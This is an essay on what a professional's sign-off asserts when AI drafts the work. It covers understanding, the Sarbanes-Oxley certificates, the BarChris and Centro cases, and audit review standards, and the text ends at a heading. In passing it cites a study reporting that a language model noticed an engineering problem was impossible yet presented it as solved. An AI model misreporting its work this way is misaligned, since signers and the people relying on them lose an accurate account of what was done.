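# What Counts as Genuine Understanding When a Professional Signs Off on AI Work

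## What a sign-off is and what it means to understand a piece of work

A sign-off is a named person's formal approval of a piece of work, given by signature, seal or electronic means. Company officers sign financial reports, auditors sign opinions on the accounts, clinicians sign notes and orders, and engineers seal drawings and calculations. Juniors, contractors and software have long produced much of what professionals sign, and the people who use the work rely on a competent person having taken responsibility for it before it was released. AI systems now draft filings, clinical notes and calculations too, and sometimes the signer is the only person who has looked at them. Most people would say that the signer has to understand the work, but they mean quite different things by that, some of which fall well short of understanding.

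### The four jobs of a sign-off

*The Signature in Law*, a history of signing from the thirteenth century to the fax machine, lists the evidential, cautionary, protective, channelling and record-keeping functions of a signature, and traces part of the list to a 1941 article by the legal scholar Lon Fuller. The list developed around documents such as contracts and wills, and for professional work it can be reduced to roughly four functions.

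A sign-off establishes who is answerable for the work. The United Nations model law on electronic commerce requires an electronic signature at least to identify a person and indicate that person's approval of the information. A sign-off also records that a review took place, who did it and when. It is meant to prompt care by warning people to look at the work before putting their name to it, though whether the warning works is an empirical question. People who rely on the work but cannot judge it themselves, such as a home buyer downhill from a new drain, take the signature as evidence that someone competent gave the work full attention.

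A signature can do some of these jobs without doing the others. If the signer looked at nothing, it still fixes who is answerable and leaves a record, though a false one, but it gives the home buyer no information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles three hundred of an AI agent's proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The book calls this position a "moral crumple zone," Madeleine Elish's phrase for a human who takes the blame for a system's failure without the authority or the information to prevent it. It treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews the agent.

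The exact legal wording of a sign-off differs by profession. Informing others is the purpose of a sign-off that depends most on what the signer understood, and the one most at risk when the signer did not produce the work.

### A drainage calculation, read, checked and understood

Suppose an engineer has to approve a storm drain for a 40-acre housing site, and an AI system has drafted the calculation. The draft uses the Rational Method, a standard way to estimate peak runoff from a small area. Iowa's transportation department, Iowa DOT, gives the formula as

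Q = CIA

where Q is the peak flow in cubic feet per second, C is a runoff coefficient (roughly, the share of the rain that runs off), I is the rainfall intensity in inches per hour and A is the drainage area in acres. The draft takes C as 0.40, I as 4 and A as 40, and arrives at 64 cubic feet per second. No conversion factor is necessary, because an inch of rain per hour on one acre happens to come to almost exactly one cubic foot per second.

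The engineer might read the draft from start to finish and find that every sentence makes sense, but every number could still be wrong.

Or the engineer might check it by redoing the multiplication, measuring the area on the survey, looking up the rainfall, and comparing the coefficient with the local table. One such table, *Runoff Coefficients for the Rational Method*, gives 0.30 to 0.50 for single-family housing, so 0.40 is within the range. Everything agrees, and the engineer now has good grounds for believing the answer is right.

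Suppose the site has a large pond, which the draft mentions once in its description of the land. TxDOT's *Rational Method*, the Texas transportation department's guidance, warns that the method does not account for storage in the drainage area. The method assumes that ponds and hollows are already full, and the guidance says designers should use another method where they are not. The engineer confirmed that the multiplication was correct, but the formula does not fit the site. The error is probably on the safe side for the drain, since a pond with room in it holds back some of the peak flow. But an engineer who checked only the numbers does not know that, and would have been just as satisfied if the formula had underestimated the peak flow.

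Any decent checklist would seem to include "is this the right method?", so better checking would probably have caught the problem with the pond. The line between checking and understanding is therefore not perfectly sharp. Still, somebody who understood the method had to put that question on the list, and the list covers only the failures its writer thought of. Understanding does not replace checking either, because an engineer who knows the method thoroughly can still miss a mistyped area.

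### What understanding adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a survey of the philosophical literature, distinguishes accepting a statement as true from grasping how things fit together. Its everyday example is a car mechanic, who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the others, while someone who has only memorised true sentences about engines can't.

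The philosopher Alison Hills has turned this idea into a list of abilities. On Hills's account, to understand why something is so is to have "cognitive control" over the connection between a fact and the reason for it. In the drainage case that means being able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why the peak flow is 64;
- give the explanation in one's own words;
- work forward from the reasons (ground cover, rainfall, area) to the conclusion;
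- do the same for a similar site where the facts are different;
- work backward from a result to the reason for it, both for this site and for a similar one.

A person can accept an explanation on someone's word and have almost none of these abilities. An engineer might correctly believe that the flow is 64 because the site is mostly lawns and roofs, but have no idea how to work out the flow for a site that is mostly car park.

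James Woodward, a philosopher of science, reached a similar conclusion by studying explanation. Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed if the starting conditions had been different. It therefore answers what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. In later work, Hitchcock and Woodward say that the answers show what the outcome depends on. The answers also show what it does not depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a charged wire. Changing the wire's shape changes the field, but changing its colour does not, so colour has no place in the explanation.

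One such question for the drain is what would happen if shops replaced houses on ten of the 40 acres. The local table gives coefficients of 0.70 to 0.95 for downtown commercial land and shopping centres. Using 0.85 for those ten acres raises the average coefficient from 0.40 to about 0.51 and the flow from 64 to 82. Someone who knows the formula only as a multiplication would stop there. But paving also gets water to the outlet faster. The method uses the rainfall intensity over the time it takes for the whole area to contribute to the flow, and shorter bursts of rain are more intense. So the intensity rises along with the coefficient, and 82 is probably too low.

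On Woodward's account, a rule can also hold over a limited range of changes and fail outside it. The encyclopedia's example is Hooke's law, which says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it breaks. The Rational Method has similar limits. Iowa DOT requires other methods above 160 acres and TxDOT sets its limit at 200, so the method would be acceptable for a 180-acre site in Texas but not in Iowa. An engineer who can say where the method stops working knows something that recalculating within its range would not reveal.

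On a workable definition drawn from these accounts, a person understands a piece of work if they can explain why it is as it is, say what would change if the facts changed, and say where it could fail. Because these are abilities, an outsider can at least try to test for them. The feeling of understanding is no substitute for them. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and psychologists find that people overestimate how well they understand things.

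Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa hold that the abilities involved in understanding are not special, since ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. This disagreement probably doesn't matter for sign-off, because they can still accept that people who understand can do the things on Hills's list. Whether understanding can be passed on by testimony matters more in practice. Hills and others think that understanding, being a skill, is hard or impossible to pass on by telling. Their opponents point to everyday cases. If a colleague explains being late with the one word "traffic", the listener understands at once, because the listener already knows how traffic works. If the opponents are right, a hydrologist could come to understand a calculation by reading the AI's explanation of it, while an office manager reading the same explanation would get at most a fact to repeat. On that view, a signer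 need not have done or redone the work, but does need enough background to use the explanation.

Woodward's test also sets no obvious limit on how detailed an explanation should be. Some critics object that a more detailed explanation will always answer more what-if questions, so the most detailed explanation always counts as the best. The test therefore describes what understanding is but leaves open how much of it a signer needs for a given signature.

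### Relying on what one cannot check

Professionals can reasonably rely on some things they do not understand. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that the ideal of relying only on what one understands is romantic and would leave people with worse beliefs. A person who has no evidence for a claim can still believe it rationally, if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Experts do this constantly. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reports an experiment that no single person could have done. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, five groups in different places then analysed it, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced.

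Likewise, the engineer who signed off on the drain did not measure the rainfall behind the intensity figure or run the field studies behind the coefficients, and nobody trusts the signature less for that.

Hardwig requires that a chain of reliance end with someone who has the evidence, because B's reasons for trusting A show that A knows the subject but don't add to the evidence for the claim itself. A rainfall table meets this condition because somebody measured the rain. It is less clear who would be at the end of the chain for an AI's draft. Suppose the engineer trusts the tool because it is right 98 times in 100. An engineer who signs a hundred drafts on that basis has good grounds for each one, but can expect two to be wrong. The tool's track record doesn't show whether this particular draft accounted for the pond. The home buyer relies on the engineer because the engineer is supposed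 to have looked at this site. If the engineer relied only on the tool's reputation, the signature gives her no more assurance than the tool's accuracy figures would.

Hardwig leaves open whether someone in B's position knows the claim "vicariously" or only the group as a whole knows it. Either way, Hardwig accepts that B may not fully understand it. A signer can likewise have strong grounds for believing a claim while understanding very little of it.

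### The output, its production and the tool

The discussion so far has covered understanding the content of the output, meaning why the figure is 64 and when 64 would be wrong. An engineer might also understand how the draft was produced, for instance whether the system took the area from the survey or filled in a typical value, and whether a calculator program did the arithmetic. Or the engineer might understand the tool's limits, meaning the kinds of task on which it tends to fail.

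An engineer who knows the tool's limits knows where to check most carefully. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on water engineering and found that six of ten commercial models did best on basic concepts and worst on engineering applications. In complex cases, the models often struggled to choose a suitable approach. Models have improved considerably since then, but the result suggests spending less time checking the arithmetic and more time checking the choice of method.

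Neither kind of background knowledge can replace an understanding of the content. Somebody could know a great deal about language models and still be unable to say whether the drain is big enough. Records of how the work was produced have a similar limit, as Ye (2026) points out for academic peer review in *When No One Owns the Judgment*. A trace can show that a criticism came from a model, but not whether the reviewer who submitted it has made the judgment his or her own. Ye has no objection to a model-generated criticism that the reviewer has assessed independently and can defend, but objects to "unowned judgment", where nobody can answer for the work's claims.

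### How an AI draft differs from a junior's

Senior professionals have always signed off on juniors' work without being able to retrace every step. AI work differs partly in its volume. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer hours each one needs, and C is the hours available. An engineer with 30 hours a week for review can give two hours each to 15 calculations. If an AI system supplies 40, either 25 go out unreviewed or each gets 45 minutes. When the load stays above capacity, review becomes nominal, meaning that it is recorded as done but could not have found the errors it was meant to catch. Naito's argument concerns places where anyone may submit work, such as patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure. An engineering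 firm decides how many drafts to generate, so nominal review there is more of a choice.

A junior's confusion also tends to show in the writing, as a clumsy paragraph or a missing step, and seniors learn to slow down there. AI systems write fluently whether or not the content is right, and Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for AI applications, notes repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. This stems from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it, as when an engineer notices the pond but assumes the system must have allowed for it.

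*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took standard problems, including some in hydrology, and changed one detail so that the usual method gave the wrong answer, much as the pond does. Different models often gave exactly the same wrong number, which suggests that they shared a mistaken method and that a second model may be a weaker check than a second engineer. The effect was smaller for more capable models, falling from 36 percentage points for the weakest to 3 for the strongest. That is progress, but it leaves the signer looking for rarer errors in work that is nearly always right.

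Finally, AI work has no author whom the engineer can question and hold to account. A junior who is asked "Did you allow for the pond?" can answer from memory, and has a job and perhaps a future licence at stake in the answer. An AI system will also reply, often usefully, but the engineer has to check that reply too, and the system has no licence to lose. The engineer also cannot count on the system to report that a problem has no solution. A junior who realised this would normally say so, but *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that a model can notice the impossibility and still present the problem as solved.

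## What the signature on a securities filing asserts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign personally for the company's quarterly and annual financial reports, in certificates filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Neither officer normally writes the report, which in a large company is the work of many people and now partly of software. The certificates therefore show fairly directly what US law requires a signer to know about work that others produced, which is less than most people would probably expect. The rules for new share and bond offerings are stricter. An Australian court went further still in 2011 and held that company directors must understand the accounts they approve.

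### The certificate, clause by clause

Section 302 of the act, now part of the U.S. Code, lists six statements that each officer must make. In shortened form they are:

| Clause | What the officer states | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have reviewed the report. | An act |
| 2 | Based on my knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing material that would make it misleading. | A belief |
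| 3 | Based on my knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results. | A belief |
| 4 | I am responsible for internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches me, and have evaluated whether they work. | A system |
| 5 | I have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them. | An act |
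| 6 | The report indicates whether the controls have changed significantly since I evaluated them. | A system |

"Material" means, roughly, important enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

No clause requires the officer to be able to explain the numbers. An officer could truthfully sign all six without being able to say why profit fell or how a rise in interest rates would affect it. The word "reviewed" comes closest to requiring this, but section 302 does not define it. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* (2016), a lawyers' guide for executives, takes it to mean that the officer has read and understood the whole filing and can give a basis for believing each statement in it. This is sensible advice, but it goes further than the statute.

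The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the release that put section 302 into effect, estimated the paperwork burden of "reading and thinking critically" about each report at five extra hours per company. It assigned a quarter of those hours to outside professionals, probably under a standard formula, even though therule called for personal reading by the officers. The five hours are in addition to any reading the officers already did, so they are not a standard for how long a review should take. They do suggest that the SEC expected officers to think about the report as well as read it.

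Clauses 2 and 3 are qualified by the words "based on the officer's knowledge", so an officer who has never heard of a hidden loan can honestly certify that the accounts omit nothing important. If the certificate stopped there, officers would be safer knowing less. Clause 4 addresses this by making them responsible for a system that brings important information to them, so an officer who heard nothing may have to explain why the system failed. The SEC strengthened this part of the rules in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), which requires the annual report to include a management report on those controls.

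However, an officer can receive information from a system without understanding it. Clause 4 addresses ignorance of the facts but leaves open whether the officer can connect them.

The SEC says that fair presentation, which officers certify in clause 3, is broader than compliance with accounting rules. It includes choosing appropriate accounting policies, applying them properly and adding whatever else investors need for an accurate picture. Choosing a policy is a question of method, like whether the Rational Method suits a site with a pond. An officer who has confirmed only that the figures follow the chosen policy has not checked everything clause 3 covers.

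### Penalties, and a certificate for the wrong report

Section 906 of the act requires a further certificate, with criminal penalties attached. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, the two officers certify that the report fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The required statement has no "based on my knowledge" in it. Knowledge comes in with the penalties:

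- An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.
- An officer who does so willfully, and with the same knowledge, faces up to $5 million, up to 20 years, or both.

The section does not explain what "willfully" adds to "knowing". Whatever it adds, the prosecution must show that the officer knew something was wrong. US courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but an officer who signed in good faith and understood very little has not committed this crime.

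Civil liability is broader in theory. The SEC can bring a case over a false section 302 certificate, and both the SEC and investors can sue for fraud. In practice, *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a review of five years of SEC enforcement by the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, found the agency disinclined to pursue section 302 violations without an underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. An officer who signs a report without understanding it is therefore unlikely to face SEC action if the report happens to be correct.

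The 2002 release forbids any change to the wording of the section 302 certificate, even a trivial one. The current rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, still forbids an officer to have someone else sign it under a power of attorney. This ban is meant to make the officer take the certificate seriously, but the fixed wording probably has the opposite effect, because it is easy to stop reading a text that never changes.

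On 2 February 2026, Twist Bioscience filed a quarterly report for the three months to 31 December 2025. According to PLI's *SOX Certifications* (2026), the chief executive's certificate began by stating that she had reviewed "this Annual Report on Form 10-K" for the year ended 31 December 2025. No such report existed, because the company's financial year ends on 30 September. On 19 February, the SEC wrote that the certificates under both sections named the wrong form and period, and asked for a full amendment, which the company filed.

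The signature on this certificate was, at the least, poor evidence that anyone had read the words above it. The mistake was in the first sentence of a one-page statement, and it still got through. Someone had most likely copied the certificate from a template, and the quarterly report itself may have been reviewed thoroughly. PLI, a legal education organisation, calls errors in these certificates frequent. Whether certificates have changed how officers behave is a separate empirical question.

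### Lower managers sign first

The chief executive of a large company cannot personally know about every contract and lawsuit. Most companies deal with this through sub-certification, in which lower-level managers sign statements about their own areas before the two officers sign for the whole company. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require sub-certification, but EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 92% of 102 companies surveyed in late 2025 used it. The most common number of signers was 11 to 20, and a quarter of the companies had more than 50.

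Sub-certification is a chain of reliance of the kind Hardwig described, and it is only as reliable as what the people at the end of the chain know. The treasurer who signs for the company's loans can be an excellent source if he or she has looked at the loan agreements. FindLaw therefore advises companies to tailor each statement to what the signer knows first-hand, and in some cases to have people affirm specific facts instead of general conclusions. It also warns that with enough signatures, nobody may know who is ultimately responsible.

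Many companies do not seem to follow this advice closely. In the survey, 68% gave everybody the same questionnaire. The most common questions ask people to acknowledge that they complied with internal controls (85%) and with the applicable rules (82%), which are conclusions. Fewer ask about specific problems, such as undisclosed issues with customers or suppliers (49%). Only 3% of companies require regular training for the people who sign, and about 30% have nobody formally assigned to examine concerns. Many respondents said that the process had never, or only infrequently, identified a concern, which makes it hard to tell a company with no problems from one where people just tick the boxes. The process can still be useful when it identifies few formal concerns, and EY notes one company's comment that it can prompt helpful conversations and edits to drafts.

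The survey also found that only 3% of companies ask whether AI was used to prepare the signer's information or disclosure. At the other 97%, a finance chief could not tell from the completed questionnaires which figures or paragraphs a model had produced.

### The stricter test for offering documents

A company that sells new securities to the public files a registration statement describing itself and the offer. If that document contains a material misstatement, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue everyone who signed it, every director, the underwriters (the banks that sell the issue) and any expert, such as an auditor, who vouched for part of it. Investors do not have to show that anyone intended to deceive them. The company has almost no defence. To avoid liability, the others have to prove that they were diligent.

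What a defendant must prove depends on who prepared the passage. For ordinary text, they must show that they made a reasonable investigation and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that the text was true. For a part that an expert prepared or certified, such as the audited accounts, every defendant except that expert need only show that they did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to. They need not investigate that part, but a clear warning sign can remove this protection. The standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing their own property.

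These duties can also apply to the annual report, because companies often incorporate it by reference into a later registration statement. The SEC noted in 2002 that a false certification may then have consequences under section 11.

The leading case is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.*, which a federal court in New York decided in 1968. BarChris built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in 1961 and went bankrupt the next year. The registration statement had overstated its sales and profits and left out serious trouble with customers who were not paying. The judge went through the defendants one at a time, and what each had read and understood came up repeatedly:

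- The president and a vice-president, who had founded the business, were men of limited education. The judge could easily believe that the document was hard reading for them, if they read it at all, and held that this made no difference. A director who signs is liable whether or not he read the document or understood it.
- The treasurer understood the company's finances thoroughly. He argued that he had relied on the auditors, but he knew facts that contradicted the document, so he had every reason to doubt it.
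- The company's young in-house lawyer, also a director, could rely on the auditors for the audited figures, because he had no personal knowledge of the books. He could not rely on his colleagues for everything else, which he had made no effort to check.
- A banker had joined the board about a month before the offering. He signed a separate signature page with only a vague idea that it was something for the SEC, and never saw the document in its final form. He too could rely on the auditors for their part, but being new did not excuse him from investigating the rest.
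- An outside lawyer on the board had drafted much of the document. He had accepted what the officers told him about contracts and board minutes that he could easily have asked to see.

The underwriters failed for much the same reason as the outside lawyer, since their own lawyers had taken management's answers on trust.

Section 11 does not require signers to understand the filing, but it does not excuse them if they don't. The founders could not defend themselves by saying they did not understand the document, although an officer charged under section 906 could. The treasurer lost a defence that the banker kept, but only because the treasurer knew the truth and signed anyway, not because he understood the document.

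The WorldCom litigation showed that underwriters may not be able to rely on audited accounts if they miss a warning sign. WorldCom, a telephone company, had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which made it look far more profitable than it was. The underwriters of its 2000 and 2001 bond sales argued that they were entitled to trust the audited accounts. In December 2004 a federal judge in New York refused to decide the case in their favour without a trial. She held that a jury could find they should have been suspicious because WorldCom reported spending a noticeably smaller share of its revenue on using other companies' lines than its main competitors did. She also held that an auditor's comfort letter about unaudited quarterly figures does not make them an expert's work, so the underwriters had to investigate those figures themselves. The underwriters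 settled before a jury decided.

A low cost ratio looks like good news to anyone who does not know the industry's usual ratio. The underwriters could have recalculated it correctly from the accounts and still not noticed a problem. Recognising it as a warning takes some idea of what determines those costs and why one company's would be so much lower than another's.

### Centro: accounts that the directors read but did not question

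Australian law has dealt with understanding more directly, in a case about two linked shopping-centre groups, Centro Properties and Centro Retail. On 6 September 2007 their directors approved the accounts for the year to 30 June. By December Centro Properties was struggling to refinance its debts and its share price had collapsed.

Companies list debts due within twelve months as current liabilities so that readers can see what must be repaid soon. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia found that Centro Properties had listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as non-current, and Centro Retail about A$500 million, which made the debts look much less urgent than they were. The Centro Properties accounts also omitted guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group gave after the year ended for an associated company's short-term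 debts. The regulator sued seven directors and the chief financial officer, who admitted most of the case against him.

The directors had a respectable defence. They had hired competent accountants and a leading audit firm, PwC, and both had assured them that the accounts met the standards. Nobody had told them that the rule for classifying debts had changed, or that staff had already found a classification error in the preliminary results and corrected it for the final accounts. They argued that if PwC had missed the remaining error, a part-time director could hardly have caught it.

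They also pointed to the volume of paper. The regulator relied partly on two pages about Centro Retail's debt in a board pack of more than 1,180 pages. Neither the plan's executive summary nor the presentation to the board included that information. The annual accounts for all the group's entities came to over 3,000 pages.

Justice Middleton rejected the argument that the volume of material excused the directors. A board controls the information it receives, so it could have prevented the overload. If there was a lot to read, the directors may have needed more time. Volume and complexity might excuse missing something in a less important document, but not in the financial statements.

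The facts also made the argument weaker than it sounds. The directors did not need the two pages, because they had been receiving reports on the group's borrowings at their regular meetings. On the day they approved the accounts, they agreed to extend one of Centro Retail's loans to 31 March 2008, well within twelve months of the balance date. A note on accounting policies in the Centro Properties accounts stated that borrowings are current unless the group has an unconditional right to defer payment for at least twelve months. None of the directors applied this rule to the borrowings they knew about, though their own expert witness agreed that the note's meaning was quite clear.

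The court expected the directors to know basic accounting terms, compare the accounts with what they already knew about the company, and ask management about anything that did not fit. They did not have to check figures, audit the accounting treatment, or be sure that there was an error. The judge wrote that "no director stood back, armed with his own knowledge," and considered the statements for himself. Reading the statements line by line without doing this would not have been enough. This standard is much closer to being able to say where a piece of work could fail than to clause 1 of the American certificate.

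Before a board approves the accounts, Australian law entitles it to a formal declaration about them from the chief executive and chief financial officer. This safeguard for directors works rather like a sub-certification. The Federal Court of Australia also found that none of the directors had asked for a declaration that met the requirements.

The law firm Clayton Utz notes in *What does the Centro case mean for directors?* that the case concerned very large sums, on a subject the board discussed regularly, rather than mistakes buried in line items or in the notes. A director who missed a subtle error in the valuation of a single shopping centre would probably have been in a much better position. The penalties were mild. The judge called the directors intelligent, experienced and conscientious. At the penalty hearing he fined the chief executive A$30,000, barred the chief financial officer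 from managing companies for two years, and fined none of the non-executive directors.

### What the rules ask about AI in 2026

These duties stay the same when a model produces the draft. The officer still certifies fair presentation, and the director still has to read and question the accounts. Under the wording of section 11, signers probably also have to investigate AI-drafted text as they would ordinary text. The section's lighter duty applies to the work of experts whose profession gives their statements authority and who consent to being named, so it probably doesn't cover the work of a language model, which has no profession and cannot consent.

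The basis for the officer's belief is less clear. Shreyas Sampath, a finance consultant, argues in *When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify* (2026) that an officer could once rely on a chain of people who could each explain their judgment, and that a model leaves a gap in that chain. Sampath describes a client whose automated system approved payments that met every threshold rule without checking the payment data, which were wrong. Some suppliers were paid too much and others too little, and the errors went into the ledger. The example involves a badly designed automated check more than AI, and "reasonable basis" is not a phrase in section 302, which refers only to the officer's knowledge. But Sampath is right that the officer ends up relying on whoever set the thresholds. Sampath advises that the finance department set them, because when IT or a supplier does, nobody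 in finance can defend them.

The main new guidance on the system described in clause 4 covers generative AI. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), whose framework most US companies use to assess their financial controls, released it on 23 February 2026. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) summarises it as six steps: govern, inventory, assess, design, implement and monitor. A company following it would list every use of AI and match the amount of human review to the risk. Deloitte also recommends that companies log the model version, prompts and approvals, and that someone validate each output and accept responsibility for it. It suggests monitoring, among other measures, how often people override the system, as a sign that the model has drifted. A very low override rate could mean that reviewers have stopped checking the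 outputs. None of the controls Deloitte lists tests whether the person who accepts an output can explain it.

Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, told a conference on 4 June 2026 that AI was changing too fast for prescriptive rules. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that Dusza said the office would probably issue reminders over the following months, and in the meantime pointed companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance on internal control. Dusza asked whether managers know which outside suppliers use AI, whether the data going into it are reliable, and whether the company's risk assessment keeps up as employees at every level build their own tools. An officer who cannot answer these questions would find it hard to certify the company's controls with much confidence.

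Brokerage firms have a duty to supervise instead of a certificate to sign. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires each firm to have a system of supervision reasonably designed to keep it within the law, with written procedures and named supervisors. FINRA said in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it warned that AI agents may act without a person validating what they do, go beyond what the user intended, or take many steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms consider where a human should step in and how to record what an agent did. Like COSO in its guidance, FINRA emphasizes the design of the system.

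In Britain the argument is about individual responsibility. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named senior manager answers for each main area of a financial firm. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that run the regime, has said that the regime already covers AI. But it is hard to say which steps are reasonable when a firm does not fully understand its own tools, which seems to be common. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they only partly understood it, often because they had bought the models from someone else. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain, by the end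 of the year, how much assurance it expects senior managers to have before it holds them responsible for harm that AI causes.

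## What the signature on an audit asserts

An outside accounting firm audits a company's accounts and signs a report, so investors do not have to take the officers' word for them. For a US public company, the firm gives its opinion in the report on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. It also states that it followed the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the body that Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee auditors, and that it believes its audit gave it a reasonable basis for the opinion. That last statement makes the audit signature stronger than the officer's certificate, because an auditor has to collect evidence.

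In the opinion, the auditor promises "reasonable assurance". According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), this is a high level of assurance, but it falls short of certainty because of the nature of audit evidence and of fraud.

In the United States the firm signs in its own name, and a separate public form names the engagement partner, who is responsible for the audit. In Britain and the EU the partner signs personally, and researchers have studied whether this makes partners more careful. Under either system, the partner on a large audit does very little of the testing, so the signature depends on several layers of people checking each other's work.

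### From the junior's workpaper to the partner

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts show that customers owe it $40 million and that it expects never to collect $2 million of that. A junior auditor writes to a sample of the customers, who all confirm what they owe. The junior records this in a workpaper, concludes that the figures are fine and signs the workpaper as its preparer. A manager then reviews it and signs as the reviewer.

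The PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, requires the manager to evaluate whether the junior did and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusion. A manager could settle the first point by matching the letters to the ledger. To settle the last, the manager has to know what the letters are evidence of. A customer's letter is good evidence that the debt exists, but a customer close to bankruptcy can confirm a debt as readily as a healthy one, so the letters provide almost no support for the $2 million.

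How closely audit work is supervised depends on the company's size and complexity, the task, the risk of a material misstatement, and the knowledge, skill and ability of the person doing the work. A manager would normally review a first-year recruit's work more closely than an experienced colleague's.

The engagement partner can hand much of this reviewing to others, but their help does not reduce the partner's responsibility. The partner must also personally review enough of the documentation to determine that:

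- the team performed the audit as planned;
- significant judgments were appropriate, and the team dealt properly with significant findings and issues;
- the evidence supports the conclusions in the audit report;
- the team has identified and communicated whatever the rules require it to tell others, such as the company's audit committee.

These duties fit with AS 1000, a standard on auditors' general responsibilities that the SEC (2024) approved that August. It replaced four older standards, and the accompanying amendments clarified the partner's duty of care in supervision and review. One of the older standards required the partner to know at least the relevant accounting and auditing rules, and to be knowledgeable about the client. The same standard warned auditors against accepting less than persuasive evidence because they believe managers are honest. An auditor who accepts weak evidence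 because a tool is usually right seems to make much the same mistake.

None of this explicitly requires the partner to understand the whole audit. But a partner probably could not determine that the $2 million was an appropriate judgment without being able to explain why it is not $4 million, or what would happen to it if the largest customer failed. For significant judgments, the partner's duty therefore comes close to requiring understanding as defined here, and closer than anything in the officer's certificate does.

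The weak point is the word "significant", because the partner does not have to read everything and relies on somebody further down to recognise that a matter is important and pass it up. Under the supervision standard, supervisors must direct the team to raise significant issues, and each team member is responsible for raising disagreements or concerns about them. This works only if the junior has a concern to raise. If an AI system drafts the workpaper and the junior forwards it without much thought, there may be nobody at that level who could have had one.

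### A second partner

Before the firm releases its report, someone outside the audit team checks the team's main judgments in an engagement quality review. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires this reviewer to be competent enough to have led the audit. It also bars anyone who led either of the company's previous two audits, though some small firms are exempt from this rule. The reviewer cannot make decisions for the team, and the client cannot use the report until the reviewer approves its release.

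The reviewer reads documents and talks to the partner and the team to examine, among other things, how large an error the team treated as material, how it responded to the risk of fraud, and what it did about the errors it found. The conversation matters for the manufacturer's $2 million because the reviewer can ask how the partner became satisfied with it and judge whether the answer makes sense. However, the standard does not specify what the reviewer should ask, and the file would probably look much the same whether the conversation was friendly or difficult.

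The reviewer may approve the report only if, after reviewing it with due professional care, he or she is "not aware of a significant engagement deficiency". Such deficiencies include a failure to obtain enough evidence and an inappropriate overall conclusion. Like the officer's "based on my knowledge", this is a statement about what the signer is aware of, but the reviewer must first do a competent review. The review covers selected judgments, so investors should not treat it as a second audit. Experiments can measure how many errors audit reviewers actually find.

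### A file that a stranger could follow

AS 1215, the documentation standard, has a test that other professions might well borrow. The audit file must contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained, what it concluded, and who did and reviewed the work and when. "Experienced" here includes having studied the company's industry and its accounting problems. The quality reviewer's record has to pass a similar test.

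In the manufacturer's case, a note saying "reviewed, no issues" would fail. The stranger would need to see which customers the team wrote to, what they replied, and how those replies led the team to accept $2 million. Writing this down may well reveal that the letters do not support the figure.

However, a file can pass this test even if the person who signed off did not understand it. A junior could write an excellent workpaper, or have a language model write it, and the partner might never open it. AS 1215 also requires the file to demonstrate that the team did the work, which a well-written description cannot do by itself.

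The 2024 amendments cut the time for assembling the final file from 45 days after the report's release to 14. The PCAOB said it made this change partly because a shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter the file improperly.

### Using work the auditor could not have done

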